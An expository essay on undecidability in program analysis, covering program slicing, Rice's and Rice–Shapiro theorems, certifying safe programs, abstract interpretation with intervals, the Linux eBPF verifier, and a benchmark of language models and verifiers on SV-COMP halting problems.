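A programmer who wants to know why a variable has a certain value at a certain line can try to remove everything that has no bearing on it. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, introduced a way to automate this, and Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, a later article with the same title, defined it exactly. A slice is a program that one gets by deleting statements from the original. Whenever the original halts on an input, the slice must halt too, and the chosen variable must take the same values at the chosen line. This program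 is close to one of his examples:

```
1   read x, y
2   total = 0
3   sum = 0
4   if x ≤ 1:  sum = y
5   else:      read z
6              total = x × y
7   write total, sum
```

The slice for the value of total at line 7 keeps lines 1, 2 and 6 as well as the test of x, and drops everything about sum and z.

The abstract of the 1981 paper states that finding a slice is unsolvable in general. The 1984 article is more precise. Finding some slice is easy, because every program is a slice of itself. What no algorithm can do for every program is find a slice with the fewest statements. To prove this, Weiser used a program like the following, where M doesn't touch x:

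```
read x
if x > 0:   run M on w
            x = 1
else:       x = 2
write x
```

Suppose we want the smallest slice that preserves the final value of x. If M halts on w, the slice must include the statement x = 1, because without it an input of 5 would leave x at 5 instead of 1. If M runs forever on w, the original program never halts when x is positive. The slice then only has to be right for the other inputs, so the smallest one omits x = 1. We could therefore tell whether M halts on w by checking whether the smallest slice contains x = 1.

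Slicing tools instead compute a slice that is correct but may be too large. Weiser's algorithm works backwards from the chosen line. It keeps each statement that sets a relevant variable, treats the variables used in that statement as relevant too, and adds the tests that determine whether the statement runs. In the program above, it keeps x = 1 whether or not M halts.

Some tools compute a dynamic slice, which has to be correct only for particular inputs. *On the computational complexity of dynamic slicing problems for program schemas* (2017) shows that finding the smallest one is still computationally hard. There can be several smallest slices, and a tool that deletes one statement at a time may produce a larger slice than necessary.

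### Changing a circuit with the fewest interventions

Each of these tasks concerns what a program does or which parts it needs. Another way to test whether people understand a system is to ask them to change it. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) use this idea to define reverse engineering, with the brain in mind, in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Doctors who treat addiction or depression with implants want to intervene in as few places as possible, and someone who understood the circuit could tell them where.

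The circuit is a finite network of nodes. At each time step, every node computes a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes that feed into it, and possibly an input symbol. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. To reverse engineer the circuit, an agent receives its complete description and a collection of sets of desired behaviours, and must produce a program. Given any set in the collection, the program must output the smallest group of interventions that gives the circuit a behaviour in that set, or "no solution" if this would take more than a given number of interventions. The definition can also limit the program's length, so that the agent can't just store a table of answers, and it can let the program make a few test interventions.

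Gurushankar and Grover prove that no program can find, for every circuit, the smallest group of interventions that produces a desired behaviour. The proof uses a behaviour that some circuits already have and others don't. The smallest group is empty exactly when a circuit already has the behaviour, so a program that could always find it would decide a semantic property, which contradicts Rice's theorem. The proof doesn't use most of the definition of reverse engineering. It shows only that a program can't always recognise when a circuit needs no intervention, and the result holds even with no limit on the program's length.

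The proof also assumes that nodes can hold infinitely many different values, such as all fractions, and compute any computable function of them. Otherwise the circuits could not express every computation. If nodes can hold only finitely many values, the circuit has finitely many states and the task is decidable, though the search may still take far too long. The proof allows no test interventions, since a test that reveals whether a circuit has a desired behaviour would answer the undecidable question directly. The assumption of infinitely many values limits what the theorem implies for real brains and machines. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that their model of the brain is not Turing-complete if its values are finite.

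Two definitions without interventions are also undecidable under similar assumptions. One requires the agent to determine whether a given node ever takes a value other than 0, and the other whether the circuit's output always stays within a fixed factor of a given function.

Some circuits are easy to reverse engineer. One example is a square grid in which a message travels along the diagonal, and the goal is to make it come out at a node off the diagonal. The agent only has to output a shortest line of nodes from the diagonal to the new destination.

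### What the theorem leaves alone

The theorem does not cover syntactic properties, and simple ones are easy to check. As a rule of thumb, Bagnara and colleagues suggest that a coding rule is decidable if it depends only on things known before the program runs, such as the types of variables or whether the text contains a "goto". It is almost certainly undecidable if it depends on the values of variables during a run or on whether the program reaches a certain point.

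One proposal is to replace several undecidable MISRA C rules with stricter syntactic ones. One of these rules forbids programs from directly accessing the contents of C's internal record of an open file. It is undecidable because a forbidden access in unreachable code doesn't count as a violation. If the rule forbade such accesses even in unreachable code, a tool could check it from the program's text, and programmers would lose very little.

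Trivial properties, which all programs have or all lack, are decidable because the answer is always the same. One example is "either halts on input 0 or doesn't". A single exception makes a semantic property non-trivial, so few of the properties people ask about are exempt from Rice's theorem for being trivial.

Questions with a fixed limit on the number of steps are also decidable. To find out whether a program halts on an input within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps. We can even decide whether it halts within a million steps on every input, provided it reads at most one symbol of its input per step. Such a program can't read past the first million symbols, so there are only finitely many cases to try, though far too many in practice.

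However, the limit must not grow with the input. Consider a program that, on an input of length n, runs M on w for n steps and then takes 2ⁿ further steps if M has halted. This program runs in polynomial time exactly when M runs forever on w. So it is undecidable whether a program runs in polynomial time, even though running time is not a semantic property.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out settling a question about one particular program. Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." No program can tell, for every program, whether it adds up the numbers from 1 to n. But program A adds them up by construction, and writing the sum forwards and backwards proves that program B computes the same total.

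## What running a program can and cannot confirm

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. If a program halts, outputs 0 or deletes a file, running it for long enough confirms this. But a program that has run for a million steps without deleting a file may delete one at the next step. A finite run can show that the program will never delete a file only if the program halts or returns to exactly the same state as before.

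A run that confirms something also provides evidence that others can check. To convince someone that a program halts, you only need to give them the number of steps it takes, since they can run it for that many steps themselves. The number is a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can always finish checking.

A family of claims is semi-decidable exactly when every true claim in it has a certificate and no false claim does. If such certificates exist, a program can try all possible texts in turn and answer "yes" when one passes the check. Conversely, if a program eventually answers "yes" for every true claim and never for a false one, the number of steps it takes to answer for a claim is a certificate for that claim.

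### When both answers are semi-decidable

A family of questions is decidable exactly when both its "yes" answers and its "no" answers are semi-decidable. Post (1944) proved this for sets of whole numbers in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*. Decidability immediately implies that both are semi-decidable, because a program that always stops with the right answer confirms every "yes" and every "no".

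For the other direction, suppose program Y confirms every "yes", program N confirms every "no", and neither is ever wrong. We can alternate between them, running one step of each at a time, until one of them confirms an answer. This always happens eventually, because the answer to every question is "yes" or "no". Running Y to the end before starting N would not work, because Y may run forever when the answer is "no".

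Halting is semi-decidable but not decidable. It follows that running forever is not semi-decidable, as the argument about V and C also showed.

Post also cites Kleene's result that an infinite set of numbers is decidable exactly when a program can list its members in increasing order. A program can list all the programs that halt without input by running more and more of them for more and more steps, but it lists them in the order in which it finds that they halt. If a program could list them from shortest to longest, we could find out whether a given program halts by waiting until the list included either that program or a longer one.

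### "There is" and "for all"

Logicians classify undecidable questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" that it takes to state them. Whatever follows these phrases must be something a program can always check, such as whether p halts on x within t steps. Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski introduced this classification independently in the 1940s, and it is now known as the arithmetical hierarchy. Its first two levels contain these patterns:

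| Pattern | Example | Symbol | Is the example semi-decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is | p halts on x: there is a t such that p halts on x within t steps | Σ₁ | Yes |
| for all | p never outputs 0 on x: for all t, p does not output 0 on x within t steps | Π₁ | No, but its opposite is |
| for all, there is | p halts on every input: for all n there is a t such that p halts on n within t steps | Π₂ | No, and neither is its opposite |
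| there is, for all | p runs forever on some input: there is an n such that, for all t, p does not halt on n within t steps | Σ₂ | No, and neither is its opposite |

Consecutive "there is" phrases count as one, and so do consecutive "for all" phrases. For example, "p outputs 0 on some input" has two "there is" phrases, one for the input and one for the number of steps, but it is still semi-decidable. Only a switch between "there is" and "for all" leads to a higher level, and each further switch adds another level.

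We can turn any question of the third pattern in the table into a question about whether a program halts on every input. For example, there are infinitely many twin primes if for every n there is a pair larger than n. We can write a program that takes n as input, searches for such a pair and halts when it finds one. It halts on every input exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes. The question of whether a machine is circle-free, in Turing's sense, fits the same pattern, since for every n there must be a step by which the machine has printed n digits.

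According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, even a method for deciding whether a program halts on a given input would not settle whether programs halt on every input. With such a method, called an oracle, we could ask whether a program p halts on input 0, then input 1, and so on. If p runs forever on some input, we eventually find that input, but if p halts on all of them, we never finish asking. No other way of using the oracle works in every case either. The oracle can't decide whether programs that consult it run forever, and a program can translate each such question into whether some ordinary program halts on every input.

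### What finitely many observations can settle

Under the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a semantic property is semi-decidable exactly when an algorithm can list finite sets of observations such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour includes at least one of those sets. An observation is a fact such as "on input 4 the program outputs 10". *The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) gives the classical version, which is about sets of numbers instead of inputs and outputs.

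Suppose we can compute a list of finite sets of input-output pairs, and a program has the property exactly when it produces every pair in at least one set. We can then confirm the property by running the program on the inputs in each listed set, for more and more steps, and answering "yes" when all the outputs in one set have appeared.

The other half of the theorem is that nothing else is semi-decidable. Two conditions must hold, and the proofs resemble that of Rice's theorem.

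First, a program can't lose the property by giving more outputs. Suppose p has the property, and q gives the same outputs as p wherever p gives one, and perhaps others, but lacks the property. Given any M and w, we write:

```
R1(n):  do both at once:  (a) run p on n
                          (b) run M on w, then run q on n
        output whichever result comes first
```

R1 behaves like p if M runs forever on w, and like q if M halts. R1 therefore has the property exactly when M runs forever on w, so a method that confirmed the property would also confirm that M runs forever.

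Second, some finite part of p's behaviour must already be enough. Suppose p has the property, but every program that gives only finitely many of p's outputs, and runs forever on all other inputs, lacks it. We then write:

```
R2(n):  run M on w for n steps
        if M has halted:  loop forever
        otherwise:  run p on n, and output the result
```

If M runs forever on w, R2 behaves like p and has the property. If M halts on w, R2 gives only finitely many of p's outputs and lacks the property. So confirming the property would again confirm that M runs forever on w.

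When both conditions hold, we can make the list by writing a small program for each finite set of observations and keeping the sets whose programs the method confirms.

Claims with "never", such as "never outputs 0", fail the first condition because a program that gives the same outputs and more may output 0. Claims with "always" or "every", such as "always outputs the sum of the numbers from 1 to n" and "halts on every input", fail the second condition because finitely many observations cover only finitely many inputs.

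For programs that may run forever on some inputs, someone who can read the program's text can confirm the same semantic properties as someone who can only run it.

Programs that are certain to halt on every input are different, as *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) explains. In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property of these programs that a method can confirm from a program's text but not by running it. Roughly, if all programs are numbered from shortest to longest, a program has the property if it outputs 0 on every input, or if its first nonzero output comes at an input n and one of the programs numbered up to n gives the same outputs on every input from 0 to n.

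Say a program has the property if it always outputs 0, or if its first nonzero output comes at some input n and a program numbered at most n gives the same outputs on inputs 0 to n. If we have the program's text, we can find its number e and run it on inputs 0 to e. If every output is 0, the program has the property, because any nonzero output would first come at an input n larger than e, and the program itself would then be one of those numbered up to n. If some output is not 0, we run the finitely many programs that could match and wait for one that does. Without the text, we could never safely answer "yes" for a program that always outputs 0, because however many zeros we had seen, the next output could be a number that none of the relevant programs produces.

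In this example, the program's text helps only by showing that the function has a short enough program. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, prove that this holds generally. For programs that halt on every input, the properties we can confirm from the text are exactly those we can confirm from the outputs and an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

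### Safety, confidentiality and response

Programs do more than return outputs. They also send messages and change files, and people write rules about this. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends the Rice–Shapiro theorem to such visible actions and applies it to three requirements:

- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
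- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer on every input.

For each requirement, he asks whether there could be a certificate for every program that violates it, and one for every program that complies.

| Requirement | Certificate for every violation? | Certificate for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

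A safety violation can be certified by the number of steps after which the forbidden operation occurs, since anyone can run the program for that long and check. There is no such certificate for compliance in general. A program can simulate a Turing machine M on input w and perform the forbidden operation only if M halts, so certifying that the program complies would certify that M never halts on w, which is not possible in general.

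A program can run M on w and then publish the secret. It meets the confidentiality requirement exactly when M runs forever, so not every compliant program can have a certificate. Another program can publish 0 at once if the secret is 0, and run M on w before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. It violates the requirement exactly when M runs forever, so not every violation can have a certificate either. Some violations are easy to confirm, such as publishing 5 for one secret and 6 for the other. Violations are hard to confirm when one run stops publishing, because Pérez-Acle's observer sees the values and their order but not their timing, and can't tell a program that has stopped from a slow one. An observer with a clock would see any difference at some definite step, so every violation would have a certificate.

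Response is the question of whether a program halts on every input with a valid answer. The entries in both columns follow from the programs Q1 and Q2 in the discussion of equivalence. Q2 answers every input exactly when M runs forever on w, which is also exactly when Q1 leaves inputs unanswered.

Pérez-Acle also draws a general conclusion from the program that never does anything visible. This program either meets or violates any given requirement about visible behaviour. If some programs meet the requirement and others violate it, the group that contains this program can't have certificates for all its members, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later.

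The requirements are still precise. "Never performs the operation" exactly describes the safe programs, but there is no general procedure for checking whether a program fits that description.

### How much a set of rules leaves out

Suppose a set of rules for certifying safe programs never certifies an unsafe one and has a checker that always finishes. The rules must then leave out infinitely many safe programs. If they left out only finitely many, we could add those by name, and every safe program would have a certificate, which is impossible.

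Pérez-Acle also shows that if the checker is n bits long, there is a safe program of at most n bits plus a constant that the checker never certifies. The constant doesn't depend on the rules. The same bound holds for programs that comply with confidentiality or response, and for programs that violate them. The proof develops the argument about V and C, and the program is about as long as the checker because it includes a copy of it.

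Abbreviating the rules doesn't help, and neither does using an infinite set of rules that a program can list, because the set of programs they certify is still semi-decidable.

The theorem does not establish what share of programs the rules leave out, or whether anyone would want to run those programs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, randomly generated programs rarely caused difficulty.

### Which explanations can come with a certificate

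An explanation can have a certificate for every program it is true of only if finitely many observations are enough to confirm it. "The program refused this applicant" meets this condition because anyone can repeat the run. "Some input makes the program reach this line" also meets it. So does "these keywords don't guarantee rejection" for a spam filter that always reaches a decision, since one accepted message containing the keywords proves it.

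Running a program usually can't confirm a claim about all its inputs, even if the program always halts. Suppose a bank's loan application includes a letter of any length. The bank's program accepts an applicant whose letter has n characters if another program M halts on input w within n steps, and refuses everyone else. It reaches a decision on every application. But an applicant's income and debts are sufficient for refusal, however long the letter is, exactly when M runs forever on w. No procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever, so there can't be a checkable certificate for every true claim of this kind. If the bank limits the length of the letter, and the other answers have finitely many possible values, a program can check the claim by trying every application, though this may take far too long.

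A proof can still certify an individual "never" claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude certifies that a program searching for a counterexample will run forever. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof a day after he announced it, and that several independently written programs also checked it. But Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments, so a proof can establish that a claim is true without giving anyone the understanding they expect from an explanation.

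Pérez-Acle advises people who write requirements to ask for something the program visibly does, such as "On input 0, it calls the audit function before it writes anything." Once this has happened, nothing the program does later can undo it. Running the program can't confirm the same requirement for every input, because no finite record covers them all.

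## Analyses that may answer "unknown"

A checker that may answer "unknown" can be automatic, sound and guaranteed to stop. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example. No program can decide for every program whether it always halts, but a checker can accept the programs that halt within 100 steps on every input and reject the rest. It never accepts a program that runs forever, though it also rejects programs that halt after 101 steps.

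Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, covers far more programs. It runs a program on approximate descriptions of values instead of the actual values. Each description must include every value a variable could have at a given point in the program, and may include others. If no value in the description causes an error, the program has no error there. If some value does, the error may be real or may come from the approximation, so the answer is "unknown".

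### Intervals

An interval [a, b] stands for all the whole numbers from a to b, and either end may be infinite. The analysis keeps one interval for each variable at each point in the program, and an empty interval for points that no run can reach. It has a rule for each kind of statement:

- After x = 5, the interval for x is [5, 5].
- Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d].
- Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one.
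- A test cuts an interval in two. If x lies in [0, 500], the test x < 100 leaves [0, 99] where it succeeds and [100, 500] where it fails.

Where two branches meet, the analysis joins their intervals into the smallest interval containing both. Joining [0, 1] and [5, 9] gives [0, 9], which includes 2, 3 and 4 although neither branch produces them.

Loops need one more step. This program counts from 0 to 100:

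```
1   x = 0
2   while x < 100:
3       x = x + 1
4   output x
```

The program reaches line 2 from line 1 and again after every pass through the loop, so the interval there must cover the value of x at every visit. It starts as [0, 0]. After one pass x is 1, and joining [1, 1] with the starting interval gives [0, 1]. The next pass gives [0, 2], and after 100 passes the interval is [0, 100] and stops growing. The analysis would be slow for a loop that counts to a billion and would never end for a loop without a limit.

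Widening solves this by guessing. *IC637 Program Analysis* (Jeon, 2025) gives the usual rule, in which the analysis compares the old interval with the new one, sets each end that has moved outwards to infinity, and keeps the others. Here the upper end grew from 0 to 1, so [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞].

| Pass | x at line 2 | after the test x < 100 | after x = x + 1 | joined with [0, 0] | next interval at line 2 |
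|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, ∞], by widening |
| 2 | [0, ∞] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] | [0, 100], by narrowing |
| 3 | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] | [0, 100] | [0, 100], unchanged |

The second pass produces nothing outside [0, ∞], so this interval is already correct. Narrowing replaces it with the smaller result of the same pass, and the third pass confirms that [0, 100] is stable. The program leaves the loop only when x is at least 100, so x is exactly 100 at line 4.

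The analysis therefore proves that if the program outputs anything, it outputs 100. Proving that the loop ends takes other methods. The result is sound because x starts inside the stable interval and no pass through the loop can take it outside. Widening always stops because each end of an interval can jump to infinity only once.

The same analysis can find code that never runs. If the loop were followed by a line that runs only when x > 100, the interval for x at that line would be empty, which proves the line is unreachable.

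### False alarms

Suppose x lies in [0, 10] and the program computes z = x − x. The subtraction rule gives z the interval [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], because it treats the two copies of x as if they could differ. If a programmer rewrites x − x as 0, the analysis gives the exact answer, [0, 0].

If the program then computes 100 / (z + 1), the analysis finds that z + 1 lies in [−9, 11], which contains 0, and warns of a possible division by zero. But z + 1 is always 1, so this is a false alarm, a warning about an error that can't happen.

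*Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) shows that the same thing happens with y = x followed by z = x − y. Each step gives the best interval for the variable it sets, but no interval can record that y equals x. The analyser Astrée therefore also stores the fact that y can be replaced with x. It computes one interval for x − y and another for the expression after substitution and simplification, then keeps only the values in both.

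An analysis that always stops but may answer "unknown" can give different results for two programs that compute the same function, so its precision depends partly on how a program is written. Rice's theorem implies that this is true of every such analysis that proves some programs free of errors but not others. Because the analysis always stops, whether it clears a given program is decidable. That property therefore cannot depend only on the program's behaviour, so there must be two programs with the same behaviour of which the analysis clears only one.

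### Why the results are hard to predict

This loop is a simplified version of one of Monniaux's:

```
i = 0
repeat forever:
    if a signal arrives:
        i = i + 1
        if i > 42:  i = 0
```

At the start of each pass, i is never more than 42, although it briefly reaches 43 before the last line resets it. Suppose we only want to know that i is below 1,000 at that point. The analysis starts with [0, 0], finds [0, 1] after one pass, and widens this to [0, ∞]. Narrowing doesn't help, because i keeps its previous interval if no signal arrives, so the analysis returns "unknown".

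Now suppose we specify only that i starts somewhere between 0 and 42. The first pass begins and ends with [0, 42], so the interval is already stable and the analysis succeeds, giving a better result with less information. In another of Monniaux's examples, an analysis finds the exact range of a variable, but no longer finds an upper bound for it when it also tracks a counter that has no effect on that variable.

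Monniaux objects that this makes tools brittle. A small change to a program, or a more precise statement about its inputs, can make a proof fail for reasons unrelated to whether the program is correct. He acknowledges that refinements of widening help in practice, but none guarantees that the analysis will find a suitable interval when one exists.

Some methods do guarantee this for certain programs. In the loop above, [0, h] is stable only if h is at least 42, because otherwise a signal can raise i from h to h + 1. A solver can find the smallest solution, 42, from equations without guessing. Some of these methods become too slow on large programs.

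A method whose result has an exact definition is also easier to test. Monniaux and his colleagues wrote an analysis that predicts which data a processor will find in its cache, a small fast memory. The analysis is exact for a model of the program that ignores the values of variables. Any other exact method must give the same results on that model, so they compared their results with those of a slower exact method and found a subtle bug in their own code.

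Polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides described by inequalities such as x + y ≤ 10, can express relations between variables that intervals can't. Analyses that use polyhedra also usually rely on widening. Monniaux tried to prove that widening is unavoidable because no program can decide whether a suitable polyhedron exists. By 2023, neither he nor several colleagues had proved this for programs whose tests are all linear.

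He did prove it for programs whose tests may contain squares. His program simulates a machine M and moves a point one place along a parabola for each step of M. It continues only while the point is on the curve, and reports an error if the point is ever below it, which never happens. If M halts, the point visits finitely many places, and the smallest polyhedron containing them never dips below the curve, so it proves that no error occurs. If M runs forever, every polyhedron containing all the places dips below the curve somewhere. A suitable polyhedron therefore exists exactly when M halts, although the program is free of errors in both cases.

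### Programs that intervals describe without loss

*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) studies the programs for which an abstraction such as intervals loses no precision. Suppose a program's only real inputs are 0 and 10. The smallest interval containing them, [0, 10], also includes 1 to 9. The abstraction loses no precision for this program if the extra inputs do not widen the interval of its outputs.

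A program that doubles its input outputs 0 and 20 on the real inputs 0 and 10. The extra inputs only give numbers in between, so they don't widen the interval. A program that outputs 100 on input 7 and runs forever on every other input has no output on 0 or 10, so its exact interval is empty, but the extra input 7 adds 100.

Being loss-free in this sense is a semantic property because it depends only on what the program outputs. A tool that analyzes a loss-free program statement by statement can still raise false alarms. For example, the program that computes x − x is loss-free, but the subtraction rule gives [−10, 10].

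Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that no program can list all the loss-free programs, and that no program can list all the others either. For this example, the proof needs two programs, built from a machine M and an input w:

```
L1(n):  run M on w
        if n = 7:  output 100
        otherwise:  loop forever

L2(n):  if n ≠ 7:  run M on w
        output 100
```

If M runs forever on w, L1 never outputs anything, so it is loss-free. If M halts, L1 outputs 100 only on input 7, so it has a loss. A list of all loss-free programs would therefore let us confirm that M runs forever, which no program can do in general. L2 is loss-free if M halts, because it then outputs 100 on every input. If M runs forever, L2 outputs 100 only on input 7 and has a loss, so a list of all programs with a loss would also let us confirm that M runs forever.

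The theorem covers every abstraction except the one that keeps all information and the one that keeps none. It also requires at least one real input and an abstraction that does not describe the real inputs exactly. If the real inputs were all the numbers from 0 to 10, for example, the abstraction would add no inputs and lose no information.

A program can nevertheless list a set of loss-free programs that contains, for every loss-free program, at least one with the same behaviour. Carpenter and Giacobazzi call such a set a covering. To build it, they turn any program p into a program like this:

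```
G(n):  if n is outside [0, 10]:  run p on n, and output the result
       otherwise:
           run p on n, and call the result v
           run p on 0 and on 10, side by side
           output v as soon as it lies in the interval of their results so far
```

If v never falls in that interval, G runs forever. On inputs from 0 to 10, G can output only numbers within the interval of the outputs on 0 and 10, so it is loss-free whatever p was. If p was loss-free, G behaves exactly like p. Applying this construction to every program therefore lists a covering. For example, it turns the program that outputs 100 only on input 7 into one that never outputs anything.

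We can make the covering decidable by adding comments that make each program on the list longer than the one before, because any set that a program can list from shortest to longest is decidable.

This doesn't contradict the first result, because the covering leaves out most loss-free programs and contains only programs that behave like them. We can always write G for an arbitrary program p, but no program can tell in every case whether G behaves like p. Carpenter and Giacobazzi suggest that the construction could lead to ways of repairing code for more precise analysis. Such a repair can change what the program does, since G runs forever in some cases where p gives an answer.

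### Checkers that accept only what they can prove

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the machine, so the kernel's eBPF verifier checks every program first and rejects any it can't prove safe.

The kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes an analysis much like the one above. For each register (a storage place in the processor), the verifier tracks the smallest and largest possible value and which bits have known values. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the verifier sets the minimum to 9 in the branch where the test succeeds and the maximum to 8 in the other. A program may read bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet only after checking that the packet has at least 14 bytes. The verifier follows the different paths through the program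 but skips the rest of a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same instruction.

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *bpf*, a proposed kernel change (Sun, 2025), describes a program that turns a random number into either 0 or −134. A later instruction contains an error but would run only if the number were −136, so it never runs. The verifier tracks each bit separately and can't rule out −136, so it rejects the program.

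Sun proposes that the kernel hand such questions back to the user's side, where a large solver looks for a proof. The kernel only checks the proof, so it doesn't need to trust the solver. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. The proof for this example has 715 steps. With this change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, and checking even the largest proofs took less than about three seconds.

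Necula and Lee introduced this idea, which they called proof-carrying code, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before it runs the program. If someone tampers with the program, the old proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

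Proof-carrying code leaves the hard task of finding a proof to the program's author, who may understand the program and can take as long as necessary. The method is still incomplete, like any sound set of rules with a mechanical checker.

All of this depends on the checker being correct. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that automatically tests whether the verifier's rules for tracking values are sound, and applies it to 16 versions of the kernel. Whether the verifier accepts a program can also depend on the kernel version, because the rules change. For example, *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2025) introduced a more precise rule for multiplication, which is now part of Linux.

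### What a partial list must contain

The verifier in effect keeps a partial list of safe programs. According to Pérez-Acle, such a list is good enough exactly when it contains every program the verifier must accept and none it must reject. It may include or omit any other safe program. A verifier that meets this condition and always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable list meets it. If the verifier may run forever on some programs, a semi-decidable list is enough.

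Hamlen and colleagues consider the strictest case, in which the checker must accept every program that obeys the policy. The programs it accepts must then match the policy exactly, so a checker that always stops exists only if the policy is decidable. "Never performs the forbidden operation" is undecidable, so no such checker exists for it. But if users only need programs that load a number and return it, a simple check of the program's text is enough.

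The same condition applies to a tool that explains programs. No tool can give the exact range of every variable in every program, but a team can ask for exact ranges for programs written in a certain style and accept "unknown" or a wider range for other programs.

Simple lists can leave out many of the machines that belong on them. Pérez-Acle tested some on every possible machine of a certain kind with three, four or five states. A list of the machines that contain no forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of the machines that publish nothing included 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. An exact method works on machines this small, so the omissions come only from the crudeness of the lists.

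A program that isn't on the list can sometimes still run under supervision. Hamlen and colleagues describe monitors that watch a program and intervene just before it does something forbidden. Monitors usually slow the program down, and stopping it partway may leave work that someone has to undo.

Another option is to rewrite the program before it runs. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and the policy is that a program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No program can decide in every case whether another program obeys this policy, and no monitor can enforce it. But a tool can rewrite every program so that its directory listings omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the tool doesn't need to determine which programs obey the policy.

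## How often undecidability is met in practice

The theorems show that every general method fails on some programs, but not how common those programs are. Under the halting theorem, a checker could fail only on programs nobody would ever write, or on half of the software in use. The only way to find out is to test methods on actual programs, and the results depend heavily on which programs are chosen.

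### Programs from a competition

SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify software. In one category, the tools try to determine whether a C program halts on every input. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five language models on all 2,328 programs from the category's 2025 edition. About two thirds of the programs always halt. The programs average about 6,000 tokens (word pieces), and the longest has nearly 97,000. Some are artificial tests of particular algorithms, and others come from real software.

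A model could answer that a program always halts, that it may run forever, or that it didn't know. If it answered "may run forever", it also had to supply a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can go round forever. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked the witness. The competition's scoring punishes mistakes far more than it rewards correct answers:

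| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always halts | +2 | −32 |
| May run forever | +1 with an accepted witness, otherwise 0 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Under these rules, answering "always halts" pays off only for a model that is right more than 94% of the time.

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model. They scored single answers and a voting method that took ten of them and returned "unknown" if any verdicts disagreed. The table also gives F1 values for single answers. F1 combines the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are right with the share of cases of that kind that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

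| Model or tool | F1, always halts | F1, may run forever | Score, one answer | Score, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | −5,145 | 546 |
| PROTON (verification tool) | | | 3,685 | |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | | | 3,334 | |
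| AProVE (verification tool) | | | 2,219 | |

The highest possible score was 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to PROTON, the best specialised tool. Voting helped the weaker models most because it made them abstain. Qwen3-32B's ten answers differed on 23% of programs, and changing its answer to "unknown" on those programs raised its score by more than 2,600 points. GPT-5's answers differed on only 3%.

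Small differences in these scores mean little. The category has four equally weighted parts, and the smallest has only 34 programs. Under the competition's formula, a single wrong "always halts" answer in that part lowers the category score by nearly 550 points, while GPT-5 and PROTON are 165 points apart.

GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of program. It failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once, but on only 1.3% of the largest group in the collection. The programs it wrongly classified as halting averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly classified as halting.

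The models may have seen these programs in training, since the competition publishes them with the expected answers. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely, partly because renaming functions and variables did not make models worse, although that check used a different collection of programs. A harder problem to avoid is that the benchmark can include only programs whose answers are already known, which excludes unsettled ones such as the Goldbach program.

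The models in the study date from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Verification tools competed again in 2026 on a changed set of 2,146 programs, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2025. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that PROTON won again, solving 1,780 programs (83%) and giving one wrong verdict. It also gave the right answer on another 162, but no checker confirmed its witnesses. UAutomizer solved 1,558 and AProVE 1,011, and neither gave a wrong verdict.

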